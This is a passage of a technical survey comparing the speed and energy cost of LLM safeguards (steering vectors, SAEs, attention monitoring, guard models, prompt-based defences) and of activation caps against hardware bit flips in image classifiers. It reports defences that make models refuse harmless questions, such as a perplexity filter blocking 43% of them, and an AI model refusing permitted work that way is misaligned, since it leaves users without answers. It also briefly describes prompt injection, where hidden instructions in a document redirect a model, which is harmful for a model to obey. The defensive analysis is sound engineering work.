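These tests handled one request at a time, so they don't measure how the methods affect a busy service. But they show that editing single dimensions needn't be slower than editing whole heads if the engineer has chosen the dimensions in advance.

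### When an intervention needs attention scores

Most interventions use values that the engine already writes to memory, but attention scores are an exception. FlashAttention, the standard method for computing attention on GPUs, processes the earlier tokens in blocks, adds each block's contribution to a running total and discards the scores. This saves a lot of memory, because a 16,000-token prompt has 256 million scores per head if every token is scored against every token.

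Scaling a head's output doesn't require attention scores. Chu et al. and Wang et al. used these scores to choose heads, but an engineer can do that once, before serving begins. A safeguard that monitors attention for suspicious patterns needs the scores during every request.

ORIGAMI uses a modified attention kernel, FlashInspect, which keeps only the attention scores above a threshold τ. One token's scores in each head add up to 1, so at most 1/τ scores can exceed τ. With a threshold of 0.01, the kernel returns at most 100 scores per token and head, however long the prompt is.

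The difficulty is that the kernel doesn't know a score's final value until it has processed every earlier token. Suppose the unscaled weights for three earlier tokens are 6, 2 and 12, and τ is 0.4. If the kernel processes them one at a time, it finds these shares of the running total:

- 6/6 = 1, so it keeps the token for now.
- 2/8 = 0.25, so it discards the token.
- 12/20 = 0.6, so it keeps the token.

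At the end, the kernel recalculates the shares it kept. The first token's share has fallen to 6/20 = 0.3, so the kernel discards it too. Discarding the second token early was safe because the running total only grows, so that token's share could not have risen above 0.25.

With prompts of 16,000 tokens and replies of 2,000, FlashInspect raised inter-token latency by 4.9% and cut throughput by 5.2%. Computing the scores a second time instead raised latency by 22.7% and cut throughput by 19.9%. Even FlashInspect slowed serving more than most of the nine interventions did on average, though those tests used much shorter prompts.

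Another approach is to save the queries and keys and recompute only the scores that the safeguard needs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM that does this. One of its examples detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the model reads. It saves only the last token's query and measures how much attention a few dozen selected heads give to the original instructions. A low score suggests that other text has drawn the model's attention away.

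The current version of the plug-in builds its interventions into the CUDA graph by default. Engineers can also attach their own Python functions, but only in eager mode. Ko and colleagues say the default slows decoding only slightly, but they give no measurements, so the plug-in can't be ranked against ORIGAMI.

The number of tokens that a safeguard reads can also affect its speed. According to the documentation for an earlier version of IBM's *vLLM.hook*, saving activations at only the last token takes the same time regardless of prompt length, and much less time than vLLM's built-in method. A gate that makes one decision at the end of the prompt can use this shortcut, but a gate that averages over the whole prompt needs activations from every token.

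### SAEs and the KV cache

SAEs slowed inference more than any other intervention that Blum and colleagues tested. Computing SAE features at one layer raised inter-token latency by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model. At five layers, the increase was close to five times as large, at 13.5% to 42.8%, and throughput fell by up to 29.9%. These delays grow with the number of layers, unlike those in EasySteer, because each SAE requires substantial computation.

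SAEs also use memory that the KV cache could otherwise use. An SAE with 32,768 features for Llama-3.1-8B has two matrices of 134 million weights each. At two bytes per weight, they together take up about 537 megabytes, enough to hold the keys and values of 4,096 tokens. This is little on an 80-gigabyte GPU, but SAEs with more features or for larger models can need several times as much.

In a test by Blum and colleagues on Llama-3.1-70B, SAEs slowed the service more by taking up memory than by adding computation. Five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. The prompts and replies were 6,000 tokens each, which put heavy demands on the KV cache. When the researchers stopped the SAE computations but left the SAEs in memory, the engine completed requests 12% faster. When they also gave the memory to the KV cache, the rate rose by another 20%. The cache grew by half, and the engine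 could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

The balance would be different for a service with short conversations, because these rarely fill the cache. The missing memory might have little effect on a homework service that answers one-paragraph questions, but a service that lets students upload textbooks would run out of space sooner.

If a service uses SAE features only to build a steering vector in advance, applying that vector adds no more overhead than applying any other. The overhead is high when the service has to compute which features are active at each token, as it would to suppress a nerve-agent feature only where it occurs.

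### Switching an intervention on for one request

ORIGAMI keeps a grid with one bit for every pairing of a request and an intervention, so that it can change only the right rows of a shared batch. Before each step, it updates the grid to match the requests in the current batch. The steering operation then changes only the rows whose bit is 1. Because the grid stays at the same memory address, the engine can change its contents without recording a new graph.

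This lets the student service steer pupils' requests and leave those of a licensed toxicology laboratory alone, even when they share a batch. But the steering operation still runs at every step, even when it changes no rows. A gate inside the graph works the same way. If it switches steering on for one request in 50, the service still launches the check and the steering operation for all 50. Gating therefore protects harmless answers from the edit but doesn't make the service much faster, unless the gate avoids a separate, large computation, such as the second run under a safety prompt in Wang and colleagues' system.

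An operator can remove the slowdown by turning an intervention off for everyone. ORIGAMI does this by disabling the intervention's operations in the recorded graph, which takes microseconds. With ordinary vLLM, the operator would have to restart the engine, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for a larger model. During a restart, the service cannot answer requests and loses the keys and values of every conversation in progress.

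Blum and colleagues tested this by running six interventions together on Llama-3.1-8B and turning them off one at a time. With all six on, throughput was 9.7% lower than with unmodified vLLM. (The token rates they give for the same test, 6,815 and 7,435 per second, imply a loss of 8.3%.) Throughput rose as each intervention was turned off, and matched unmodified vLLM once all six were off. Each intervention slowed the system by about 1.6% on average, close to the 1.84% for interventions running alone, so the slowdowns roughly add up. A service can therefore keep a safeguard installed but inactive without losing speed, and turn it on when a new kind of attack appears.

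The plug-in that Ko and colleagues describe also lets each request override the steering vector, its strength and the layers where it acts, so a server can give each user separate settings without loading another model.

Shared prompts limit this flexibility. Many requests to the same service begin with identical instructions, and engines save time by computing the keys and values for that text once and reusing them. But a vector added at layer 12 changes the keys and values in every later layer, so a steered request can't safely reuse what an unsteered one has stored. ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different interventions for requests that share stored keys and values. If the student service steered pupils but not the laboratory, it would have to store separate keys and values for each group's instructions or compute them again.

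### Computing a new edit for every token

So far the edits have used vectors or factors chosen in advance. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, tested a method that calculates a different change for every token. Their method, FLAS, takes a description of the desired behaviour in plain language. A small network then moves the activation in N steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

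where c is the description, T sets the strength, and v is the direction that the network computes. Because v depends on the current activation, the direction can change after each step. Jin and colleagues normally use three steps, so the small network has to run three times for every token.

They compared it with fixed vectors and with HyperSteer, which uses a much larger network to turn the description into a single vector before the reply begins. The table gives times in milliseconds on one A100 GPU, with one request at a time and 128-token replies.

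| Method | Gemma-2-2B: prompt | Gemma-2-2B: each token | Gemma-2-9B: prompt | Gemma-2-9B: each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.0 | 34.1 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Difference of means | 35.9 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
| Vector taken from an SAE | 36.5 | 34.0 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 | 182.3 | 57.9 |
| FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 | 93.6 | 79.5 |

Fixed vectors made almost no difference to speed. The SAE method added little delay because it adds a stored vector and never runs the SAE. HyperSteer more than tripled the time to process the prompt but hardly slowed the rest of the reply, while FLAS slowed every token.

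On Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer becomes faster than FLAS once the reply is longer than about five tokens. A 128-token reply takes about 7.3 seconds without steering, 7.5 with HyperSteer and 10.2 with FLAS.

FLAS makes each token take 39% longer on the 9B model, although three runs of its 255-million-weight network should add only about 8% to the computation. Jin and colleagues say that they haven't optimised the code, and they expect the delay to fall to about 20%. The baseline isn't optimised either. An A100 should take roughly 10 milliseconds to read the weights of a 9B model, but the unsteered model took 57 milliseconds per token. The same percentages may therefore not hold in a fast serving engine.

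The extra time improves steering, at least on AxBench, a general test that scores replies from 0 to 2 for including a given concept while following the user's instructions and staying fluent. With concepts that weren't in the training data, FLAS scored 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B and HyperSteer scored 0.934. Asking for the concept in the prompt, a much simpler method, scored 1.091, almost as high as FLAS. The gap was larger on the smaller model, where FLAS scored 1.015 and prompting scored 0.762. Using one step instead of three would save time, but it lowered FLAS's score on the smaller model to 0.837.

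AxBench covers ordinary concepts, such as references to numbers or dates, and doesn't test refusals. FLAS might be worth the slowdown for a safeguard that has to adapt to each token, but Jin and colleagues didn't measure that.

### Storing the edit in the weights

An edit that is the same at every token of every request can avoid nearly all of this runtime overhead, because an engineer can store it in the weights before serving begins.

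AUSteer's edit can be built into the model's weights because its scaling factor, 1 + γᵢ, stays the same for every input once the engineer has set it for a task. Multiplying row i of an MLP block's output matrix by that factor has the same effect as scaling dimension i of the block's output, and it would eliminate the 2.8% increase in running time. Arditi and colleagues showed that a refusal direction can be removed in the same way, by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

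Adding a fixed vector is slightly different because Llama's output matrices have no constant term. The engineer has to add one, which requires 4,096 additions per token, though the engine can usually include them in an existing operation. The stored vector also acts on every token, including those in the prompt, which contrastive activation addition normally skips. It would therefore change how the model processes the prompt as well as how it answers.

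An engineer can permanently store an edit in a model's existing matrices only if those matrices can reproduce how the edit depends on the input. This rules out permanent storage for gating, conditional refusal, FLAS and any method that sets an SAE feature to a chosen value only when the feature is active.

The student service would need a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B to serve pupils with a stored edit and the toxicology laboratory without it. That copy would take up 16 gigabytes of memory, which could otherwise hold the KV cache for about 120,000 tokens, or 15 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. A steering vector, which the service could switch on or off for each request, takes 8 kilobytes.

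Adapters offer a compromise for some edits. A LoRA adapter stores a change to a weight matrix as two much smaller matrices, and existing serving systems can apply a different adapter to each request while sharing one model. Removing a direction r changes a matrix W by −r(rᵀW), which an adapter can store as one column and one row. For the 64 attention and MLP output matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, this would add about 1.7 million arithmetic operations per token, an increase of 0.01%. As with steering, most of the delay would come from running extra GPU kernels at each layer. Blum and colleagues point out that adapter systems run the same kind of calculation for every request, with only the weights changing, so they can't replace a system that also has to check conditions or read activations.

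## How much energy does each choice use?

An intervention that slows serving usually uses more energy too, but reply length and batch size affect energy use much more.

### What sets the energy of a reply

A reply's energy is roughly the energy per token multiplied by the number of tokens written. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, running language models with the vLLM engine on H100 and B200 GPUs. On average, models wrote 717 tokens in ordinary conversation and 6,988 when reasoning through hard problems. Energy per reply rose by a factor of 25, from 184 to 4,625 joules, although the replies were only about ten times as long.

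One model, Qwen 3 32B on a single B200, shows why energy rises faster than length.

| | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Joules per token, largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per reply | 95 | 2,192 |

Long replies fill the KV cache, so the engine can handle fewer of them at once. A GPU also draws static power whether or not it has work to do, and in a small batch fewer tokens share that power. Across the models that Chung and colleagues tested, a larger batch could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a two- to threefold difference between small and large batches on H100s.

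Memory use can therefore affect energy even when it adds no computation. With GPT OSS 120B, one H100 had room for a batch of 64, while two had room for 2,048. Using the second GPU cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. A guard model or a set of SAEs that shares a GPU with the main model tends to raise energy per token, because it leaves less memory for the batch.

Reading a token normally takes less energy than writing one, since the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, express the energy of a request as

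E = a·d²L·n + b·dLR·(nm + m²/2) + (c + e·dL)·m

where n is the number of tokens read, m the number written, d the width of the residual stream and L the number of layers. R is the ratio of key/value heads to query heads, which is 8/32 = 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B. The first term covers prefill, the second covers reading the KV cache, and the third covers the rest of the work for each new token. They fitted the constants a, b, c and e to measurements of 13 models on H100s, and the formula's average error was 12%. A guard model that reads a long conversation and writes a one-word verdict uses energy mostly through the first term.

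The formula can also be used to estimate the extra energy needed when requests can't share prompt computation. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that a typical request from an AI agent, with its very long prompt, takes 13.0 times as much energy as an ordinary request, or 4.8 times as much if the engine can reuse stored keys and values. An agent's request that can't reuse them because its steering settings differ would therefore take about 2.7 times as much energy as one that can, an increase far larger than the steering operation itself adds.

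Chung and colleagues measured only the GPUs, which account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy, so the full figures would be higher.

### Energy by component

Measuring the energy used by one part of a model is difficult because a GPU's power sensor updates every 20 to 50 milliseconds, while an attention block may finish in a tenth of a millisecond or less. Jain, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Transformers*, therefore saved each component's input, ran the component on it 10,000 times in a row, and divided the total energy by 10,000. They repeated this measurement 20 times. For most models, the components' energy added up to over 90% of the whole model's energy, which was measured separately.

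The table covers one layer of Llama-3.2-3B on an RTX 5000 Ada GPU. The shares of arithmetic are calculated from the sizes of the model's matrices. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each block processes it.

| Component | Share of arithmetic | Energy (millijoules) | Share of the layer's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 75% | 54.6 | 59% |
| Attention block | 25% | 23.9 | 26% |
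| Two normalisation steps | about 0.01% | 7.5 | 8% |

Normalisation uses hundreds of times more energy than you would expect from the amount of arithmetic it does. The GPU has to start the operation, fetch the stream from memory and write it back, however little it calculates. In 16-bit models it also converts the numbers to 32 bits and back, so normalisation took more energy in 16-bit precision than in 32-bit.

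Jain and colleagues approximate each component's energy as

E ≈ E₀ + k × operations

where E₀ is a fixed amount and k is the energy per additional operation. The fixed part can be large. When they gave GPT-OSS-20B a prompt of 128 tokens instead of 8, the energy of one pass rose by only 56%, from 18.4 to 28.8 joules. The value of k also differs between components and is highest for attention, which moves more data for each calculation than the MLP does.

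One way to estimate the energy of steering is to compare it with normalisation. Adding a vector to the stream is simpler than normalising it, but both make a small change to every number. One normalisation step took about 3.7 millijoules, and a full pass through the model took 3,262. By this estimate, steering one layer would add about 0.1% to the energy and steering all 28 layers about 3%. The one-layer figure is thousands of times larger than the share of arithmetic that a steering vector adds. The estimate may be too high for a serving engine, which can merge small operations, and measurements this close to the sensor's limit are imprecise.

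By the same figures, one of the layer's 24 attention heads uses about a millijoule, or 0.03% of the energy of the pass. Switching off a few heads would save very little energy even if the GPU could skip their work.

### Measured energy for text-based defences

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 defences on six models with up to 16 billion weights. The defences filter or reword prompts, add instructions, or check replies, and none edits activations. To measure energy use, the team ran harmless questions from the Open Assistant collection on a server with A6000 GPUs. They don't name their measuring tool, and they advise treating the results as relative.

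These are the averages per question for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds | Joules | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 | 3,005 | – |
| ICD (examples of safe replies in the prompt) | 120 | 408 | 10.2 | 2,476 | −18% |
| Retokenization (splits the prompt differently) | 120 | 459 | 11.4 | 2,766 | −8% |
| Self-Reminder (safety instructions) | 108 | 455 | 11.3 | 2,768 | −8% |
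| LlamaGuard (a guard model checks the reply) | 789 | 502 | 12.4 | 2,988 | −1% |
| PriorityGoal (instructions to put safety first) | 811 | 493 | 12.4 | 3,092 | +3% |
| Self-Defend (the model first judges the request) | 214 | 532 | 13.5 | 3,259 | +8% |
| PPL (blocks prompts with improbable wording) | 77 | 544 | 13.4 | 3,265 | +9% |
| Self-Exam (the model checks its own reply) | 624 | 560 | 14.0 | 3,360 | +12% |
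| Self-Paraphrase (rewords the prompt) | 183 | 568 | 14.1 | 3,421 | +14% |
| Intention Analysis (works out the user's aim first) | 579 | 634 | 16.4 | 3,868 | +29% |
| SmoothLLM (answers several altered prompts) | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 | 17,883 | +495% |

Energy use is almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens generated, at 5.9 to 6.3 joules per token in every row. SmoothLLM uses six times as much energy because it generates six times as many tokens. Its energy use increased by a similar amount in the other five models, by 481% to 533%.

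Reading a token takes much less energy than writing one. PriorityGoal made Llama read 12 times as many tokens, and energy use rose by 3%. Comparing PriorityGoal with the undefended model suggests that reading a token takes about 0.2 joules, a thirtieth of the energy for writing one. The same comparison gives about 0.18 joules for Intention Analysis but only about 0.05 for Self-Exam, so 0.2 is rough and may be too high. With Intention Analysis, DeepSeek-V2-Lite read nearly eight times as many tokens but wrote replies half as long, so energy use fell by 46%.

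Zhang and colleagues measured energy use with LlamaGuard at between 2% below and 4% above that of the undefended model. Either the guard used very little energy, or the measurement missed some of it. They also list LlamaGuard and SmoothLLM as the two most expensive defences, in LlamaGuard's case because of the tokens it reads. That ranking may hold for an API bill, but LlamaGuard's energy figures don't support it.

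The perplexity filter, PPL, should in principle use the least energy of the defences, since it only scores the prompt. It still raised energy use by 7% to 10% across the six models, mostly because the average reply was longer. PPL refused 43% of the harmless Open Assistant questions sent to Llama, which should have sharply reduced the average reply length, so the averages probably leave out the prompts it blocked. The filter's own calculation may use almost no energy.

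Using more energy didn't reliably improve safety. On plain harmful requests, SmoothLLM reduced the share that Llama answered from 7.5% to 7.0%, while Self-Defend reduced it to 1.5% with 8% more energy. The comparison is unfair to SmoothLLM because it targets jailbreaks, which this test doesn't contain. Self-Defend also raised the rate of outright refusals on harmless questions that sound alarming from 4.8% to 17.2%.

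### Estimates for probes, steering and SAEs

Zhang and colleagues left activation edits out of their comparison, but the speed tests of such edits allow an estimate. If an intervention cuts throughput by a fraction ℓ and the GPU's power stays constant, the energy per token rises by

ℓ / (1 − ℓ)

Blum and colleagues measured an average throughput loss of 1.84%, which would raise energy use by 1.87%. If a test measures the increase in time instead, energy use rises by the same percentage as time.

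The estimates below start from the 3,005 joules that Llama-3.1-8B used per question without a defence. For 1,000 requests from the student chat service, that is 3,005 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. The estimates assume that power stays constant, replies keep their length, and percentages from other models and GPUs apply here. The guard is as large as the main model and uses 0.2 joules for each token it reads. It reads 722 tokens per request, the number LlamaGuard added.

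| Intervention | Basis of the estimate | Extra energy per 1,000 requests (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 722 tokens read | about 150 (5%) |
| Probe on one layer | Below-average loss in ORIGAMI | under 60 (2%) |
| Vector at one layer | 1.2% more time per token in ORIGAMI | 36 (1.2%) |
| Selected heads | 3.5% to 11.8% more running time | 105 to 355 |
| Up to 100 single dimensions | 2.8% more running time | 84 (2.8%) |
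| SAE features at one layer | 2.6% to 9.1% more time per token | 80 to 270 |
| SAE features at five layers | 13.5% to 42.8% more time per token | 410 to 1,290 |

The figures for heads and dimensions come from research code that handled one request at a time, while those for layers and SAEs come from a fast serving engine. The table therefore isn't evidence that editing a layer uses less energy than editing 100 dimensions. Of the activation methods here, only the SAE at five layers clearly uses a lot of extra energy. If a probe screened requests and passed 5.5% of them to the guard, the guard's energy use would fall from 150 kilojoules to about 8.

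The constant-power assumption held well for the text defences. Dividing joules by seconds in the results of Zhang and colleagues gives 235 to 250 watts for every defence on Llama-3.1-8B. The assumption would fail for an intervention that leaves the GPU waiting for the CPU, because a waiting GPU draws less power. EasySteer's eager mode cut throughput by 56% to 82%, which at constant power would increase energy per token by 127% to 456%. If only a third of the GPU's power were static, meaning drawn even while it waits, and the useful work per token took the same energy as before, the increase would be 42% to 152%.

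The increase in latency can also understate the increase in energy. Chung and colleagues compared models in 8-bit and 16-bit precision. The 8-bit versions need extra conversion steps, some of which run as separate small operations, as a steering edit might. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, the median increase from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision was 7% in latency but 30% in energy.

The assumption about reply length matters more. A steering vector that made replies 5% longer would add 25 tokens and about 150 joules per request, which is as much energy as the guard model uses. The speed tests by Xu and colleagues did not measure this effect because their vectors were all zeros. An energy comparison therefore needs token counts for both steered and unsteered replies.

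All these energy figures would be much smaller in a busy service. The A6000 took 25 milliseconds to write each token, close to the time it needs to read the model's weights, which suggests that it handled one request at a time. Qwen 3 32B, a model four times as large, used 95 joules per reply on a B200 with a full batch, about a thirtieth of what the A6000 used. Moving to large batches on a newer GPU would save far more energy than choosing a finer intervention. It would also increase the guard's share of the total energy. Batching lets many replies share one reading of the weights, but a guard already reads its tokens in parallel, so it gains less. With large enough batches, a guard as large as the main model could nearly double the energy, because it doubles the arithmetic.

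A smaller guard model saves less energy than its size suggests. Niu and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 70 billion weights used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the version with one billion. They describe energy use as growing faster than model size, but here it grew much more slowly, increasing 7.3-fold for a 70-fold increase in size.

### Refusals and repeated questions

A refusal saves the energy of the tokens the model doesn't write, so the saving depends on when the service refuses. The next table shows energy use for the average question for Llama-3.1-8B, based on the estimates of 0.2 joules per token read and 5.9 per token written. The first row includes the energy that a guard as large as the main model uses to read the prompt. The other rows leave out the energy of the check.

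| When the service refuses | Joules spent | Joules saved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main model starts | 13 | 2,992 |
| The model writes a 50-token refusal | 310 | 2,695 |
| A classifier stops the reply halfway | 1,510 | 1,495 |
| After the full reply | 3,005 | 0 |

These savings are tiny when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, refusing all such requests before the main model starts saves about 0.3 kilojoules per 1,000 requests, while the guard uses 13 kilojoules processing the prompts. To save energy overall, the guard would have to block more than one request in 230. A service under heavy automated attack might reach that rate, but a homework service normally wouldn't.

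When the service wrongly refuses a pupil who then asks again, the energy in the "spent" column is wasted. Self-Exam wastes a lot because it checks a reply the model has already written. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, it raised Llama's outright refusals from 4.8% to 19.2%, or by 144 in every 1,000. If each of those pupils asked once more, and each attempt took the average 3,360 joules, the repeats would add 484 kilojoules per 1,000 questions, or 14%. On the ordinary Open Assistant questions, the same calculation gives 35 repeats and 118 kilojoules. For the same 144 mistakes, a guard that refused before the main model started would waste only about 2 kilojoules, and a steered model that wrote short refusals would waste about 45.

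If the pupils give up instead, the service appears to save energy. If PPL's average of 3,265 joules covers only the questions it let through, and blocking a question takes 13 joules, then refusing 429 of 1,000 harmless questions would cut total energy by 38% compared with the undefended model. But the service would answer only 571 questions and use about 3,275 joules per answer, more than the undefended model uses.

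## In image classifiers, do limits per neuron protect better than limits per layer?

Hardware faults can make a well-trained network unsafe even on harmless input. A stray particle or an ageing memory cell can flip a single bit, which can turn an ordinary number into an enormous one. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020, a different team from the two Chen groups cited earlier) describes a driving network whose steering angle jumped from 156.58 degrees to −46.47 after one fault. The paper's safeguard, Ranger, capped the network's activations and brought the angle back to 156.91 degrees.

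The traditional protection runs every calculation three times and takes a majority vote. Capping activations needs little more than a comparison for each one. Engineers have built caps for whole layers and for single neurons, mostly in networks that classify images.

### What one flipped bit can do

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its size is normally

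(1 + fraction) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

where e is the number that the exponent bits spell out. A weight of 0.5 equals 1 × 2⁻¹, so e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of those bits flips to 1, e becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit would change the weight by only 0.00000006. Every weight between −1 and 1 has a 0 in the first exponent position, so most weights in a typical network could grow this way.

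Suppose a neuron multiplies the faulty weight by an input of 1 and adds 3 from its other inputs. It should output 3.5, but it outputs about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Most image classifiers then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The huge value therefore passes to the next layer, where it outweighs everything the network has computed from the image. A huge negative value does less harm because ReLU sets it to zero.

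The main tests of these caps used fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) used a format with 15 bits for the whole-number part, so the worst upward bit flip turns 0.5 into 16,384.5. That error is large enough to ruin an answer, but flipping an exponent bit can produce a far larger one, so accuracy under faults could be different in floating point.

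### What each cap lets through

A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights across an image and produces one activation per set at each position. Researchers in this field count each of those activations as a neuron. Three methods cap them differently:

- Ranger stores a lower and an upper bound for each activation layer, taken from the extremes on about a fifth of the training images. It moves any value outside the bounds to the nearest bound.
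- *FT-ClipAct* (2019), a study of faults in the memory that holds a network's weights, also uses one cap per layer, but sets any value above it to zero.
- FitAct gives each neuron its own cap and also sets values above it to zero.

Suppose neuron A normally outputs up to 100, while neuron B in the same layer never exceeds 2. A cap for the whole layer has to be about 100, or it would cut off A's normal outputs. The table shows what each method passes on.

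| Protection | A outputs 80 (normal) | B outputs 1 (normal) | B outputs 60 (fault) | B outputs 16,000 (fault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1 | 60 | 16,000 |
| Ranger, layer cap of 100 | 80 | 1 | 60 | 100 |
| FT-ClipAct, layer cap of 100 | 80 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| FitAct, caps of 100 and 2 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both layer methods miss the error of 60, which is 30 times B's normal maximum. Ranger also turns the error of 16,000 into 100, which is still far too high for B. None of the methods would catch a fault that changed B from 0.1 to 1.9.

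Real layers have this problem too. Ghavami and colleagues tried a range of caps for the whole second layer of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, while flipping bits at random. Lowering the cap helped at first, but below a certain point the network became much less accurate even without faults. A large gap remained between its accuracy with and without faults. Looking for the cause, they found that the maximum outputs of the layer's individual neurons differ widely.

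The position of a cap in the network also matters. Chen and colleagues describe a layer capped at 10, then a pooling step, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, then a layer capped at 1,000. A fault during pooling could turn 2 into 1,026, and the next cap would reduce it only to 1,000. Ranger therefore repeats the cap of 10 after pooling.

### Training a cap for every neuron

Nobody could set hundreds of thousands of caps by hand, so FitAct trains them. It starts each cap at the neuron's highest output on the training images, freezes the network's weights and then minimises

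classification loss + (ζ / N) × Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the cap of neuron i, N is the number of neurons and ζ sets how strongly training favours low caps. A cap can fall until it starts to make classification worse.

A hard cut-off gives the training no useful slope to follow, so FitAct uses a smooth version:

f(x) = max(0, x / (1 + exp(k(x − λ))))

With λ = 2 and k = 10, an input of 1 stays almost exactly 1, while an input of 3 becomes about 0.0001. The formula printed in the paper is equivalent only if k is negative; with a positive k, it would block normal values and pass faulty ones. Training the caps took 1 to 21 minutes, about 6% of each network's original training time.

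### Accuracy under faults

Ghavami and colleagues flipped random bits in the memory that holds the weights and the caps. The figures show the percentage of images classified correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, when each bit had a three-in-a-million chance of flipping.

| Network | No faults | Faults, layer caps (FT-ClipAct) | Faults, neuron caps (FitAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
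| ResNet50 | 95.0 | 52.5 | 84.8 |
| VGG16 | 93.6 | 61.6 | 90.3 |

Without protection, VGG16's accuracy under faults fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Ranger gave almost no protection at this fault rate. At lower rates, granularity mattered less, and FT-ClipAct protected well up to about one bit flip per million bits.

Neuron caps protect better in this comparison, but granularity may not explain the whole difference. FitAct trains its caps to be as low as possible, whereas Ghavami and colleagues say that the layer methods take theirs from the highest activation observed. A fairer test would train one cap per layer with the same loss. Their experiment with VGG16's second layer suggests that even a well-chosen layer cap would protect less well than neuron caps, but it covers only that layer.

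Ranger did much better in tests by its developers, Chen and colleagues. Across six image classifiers, a single fault changed the answer 14.9% of the time without Ranger and 0.44% of the time with it. Ranger didn't reduce any network's accuracy when there were no faults.

The two teams tested very different amounts of damage. Chen and colleagues flipped one bit per image in a computed value, or up to five in a further test, and assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory. Ghavami and colleagues flipped bits in memory. If the 29.6 megabytes they report for VGG16 are parameters, a rate of three in a million means about 700 flipped bits at once. A network can probably tolerate one activation stuck at a layer's maximum, but not hundreds. Caps per layer may therefore be enough for a device with protected memory.

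The teams also disagree about what to do with a value above the cap. Ghavami and colleagues attribute Ranger's poor results to its replacing a faulty value with a large one. Chen and colleagues tried zero instead and report that VGG16 then misclassified three of five inputs. They don't explain how they chose the five, but elsewhere they say that five of 50,000 unseen images made a value in VGG16 exceed a bound without any fault. If these are the same five, setting values to zero would cause only three errors in 50,000 images.

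An engineer can make a layer's limit stricter by lowering it, without setting a separate limit for each neuron. Chen and colleagues lowered the limits in a steering network from the highest value observed to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults that swung the wheel by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, but the average steering error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

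### An independent comparison

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) tested five software safeguards on five small networks in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, using faults modelled on real GPU failures. Methods that limit the range of activations did best overall. Two of these, Ranger and Adaptive Clipper, masked up to 58% of faults, well below the 97% that Chen and colleagues report for Ranger.

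The results depended heavily on the kind of fault. With Swap ReLU6, which uses an activation function that caps every value at 6, ResNet18 lost at most 13% of its accuracy when single weight bits flipped, but more than 35% when the GPU's arithmetic units produced errors. The comparison didn't include FitAct, so it doesn't show whether limits per neuron would still protect better than limits per layer under more realistic faults.

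### Counting and storing the caps

VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers. The standard design produces 276,480 activations in those layers for each 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. The table includes one cap per unit, at four bytes each. A channel is the set of activations that share the same weights. The last row is a hypothetical compromise.

| Granularity | Caps | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 4 bytes |
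| Layer | 13 | 52 bytes |
| Channel | 4,224 | 17 kilobytes |
| Neuron | 276,480 | 1.1 megabytes |
| Neuron in the last three layers, layer elsewhere | 6,154 | 25 kilobytes |

Ranger would store 26 numbers because it uses a lower and an upper bound for each layer. FitAct increased VGG16's memory by 0.86 megabytes, or about 215,000 caps, so Ghavami and colleagues probably used a slightly smaller version of the network. For ResNet50, the same calculation gives about two million caps.

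The memory that stores the caps can also develop faults. At three flips per million bits, about 20 of the flips in VGG16 would hit FitAct's caps. If a flip raised a neuron's cap from 2 to 16,386, the neuron would lose its protection. The test included faults in the caps, so the accuracy figures already reflect them.

FitAct increased memory use by 0.6% to 5.4% and running time by 4.5% to 11.1% across three networks. On other networks and hardware, Ranger increased the average running time by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. Esposito and colleagues measured increases of up to 7.5% for Ranger. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these tests how much of FitAct's extra time comes from its per-neuron limits. Part of it may come from the exponential in the smooth function, which an engineer could replace with a plain comparison after training.

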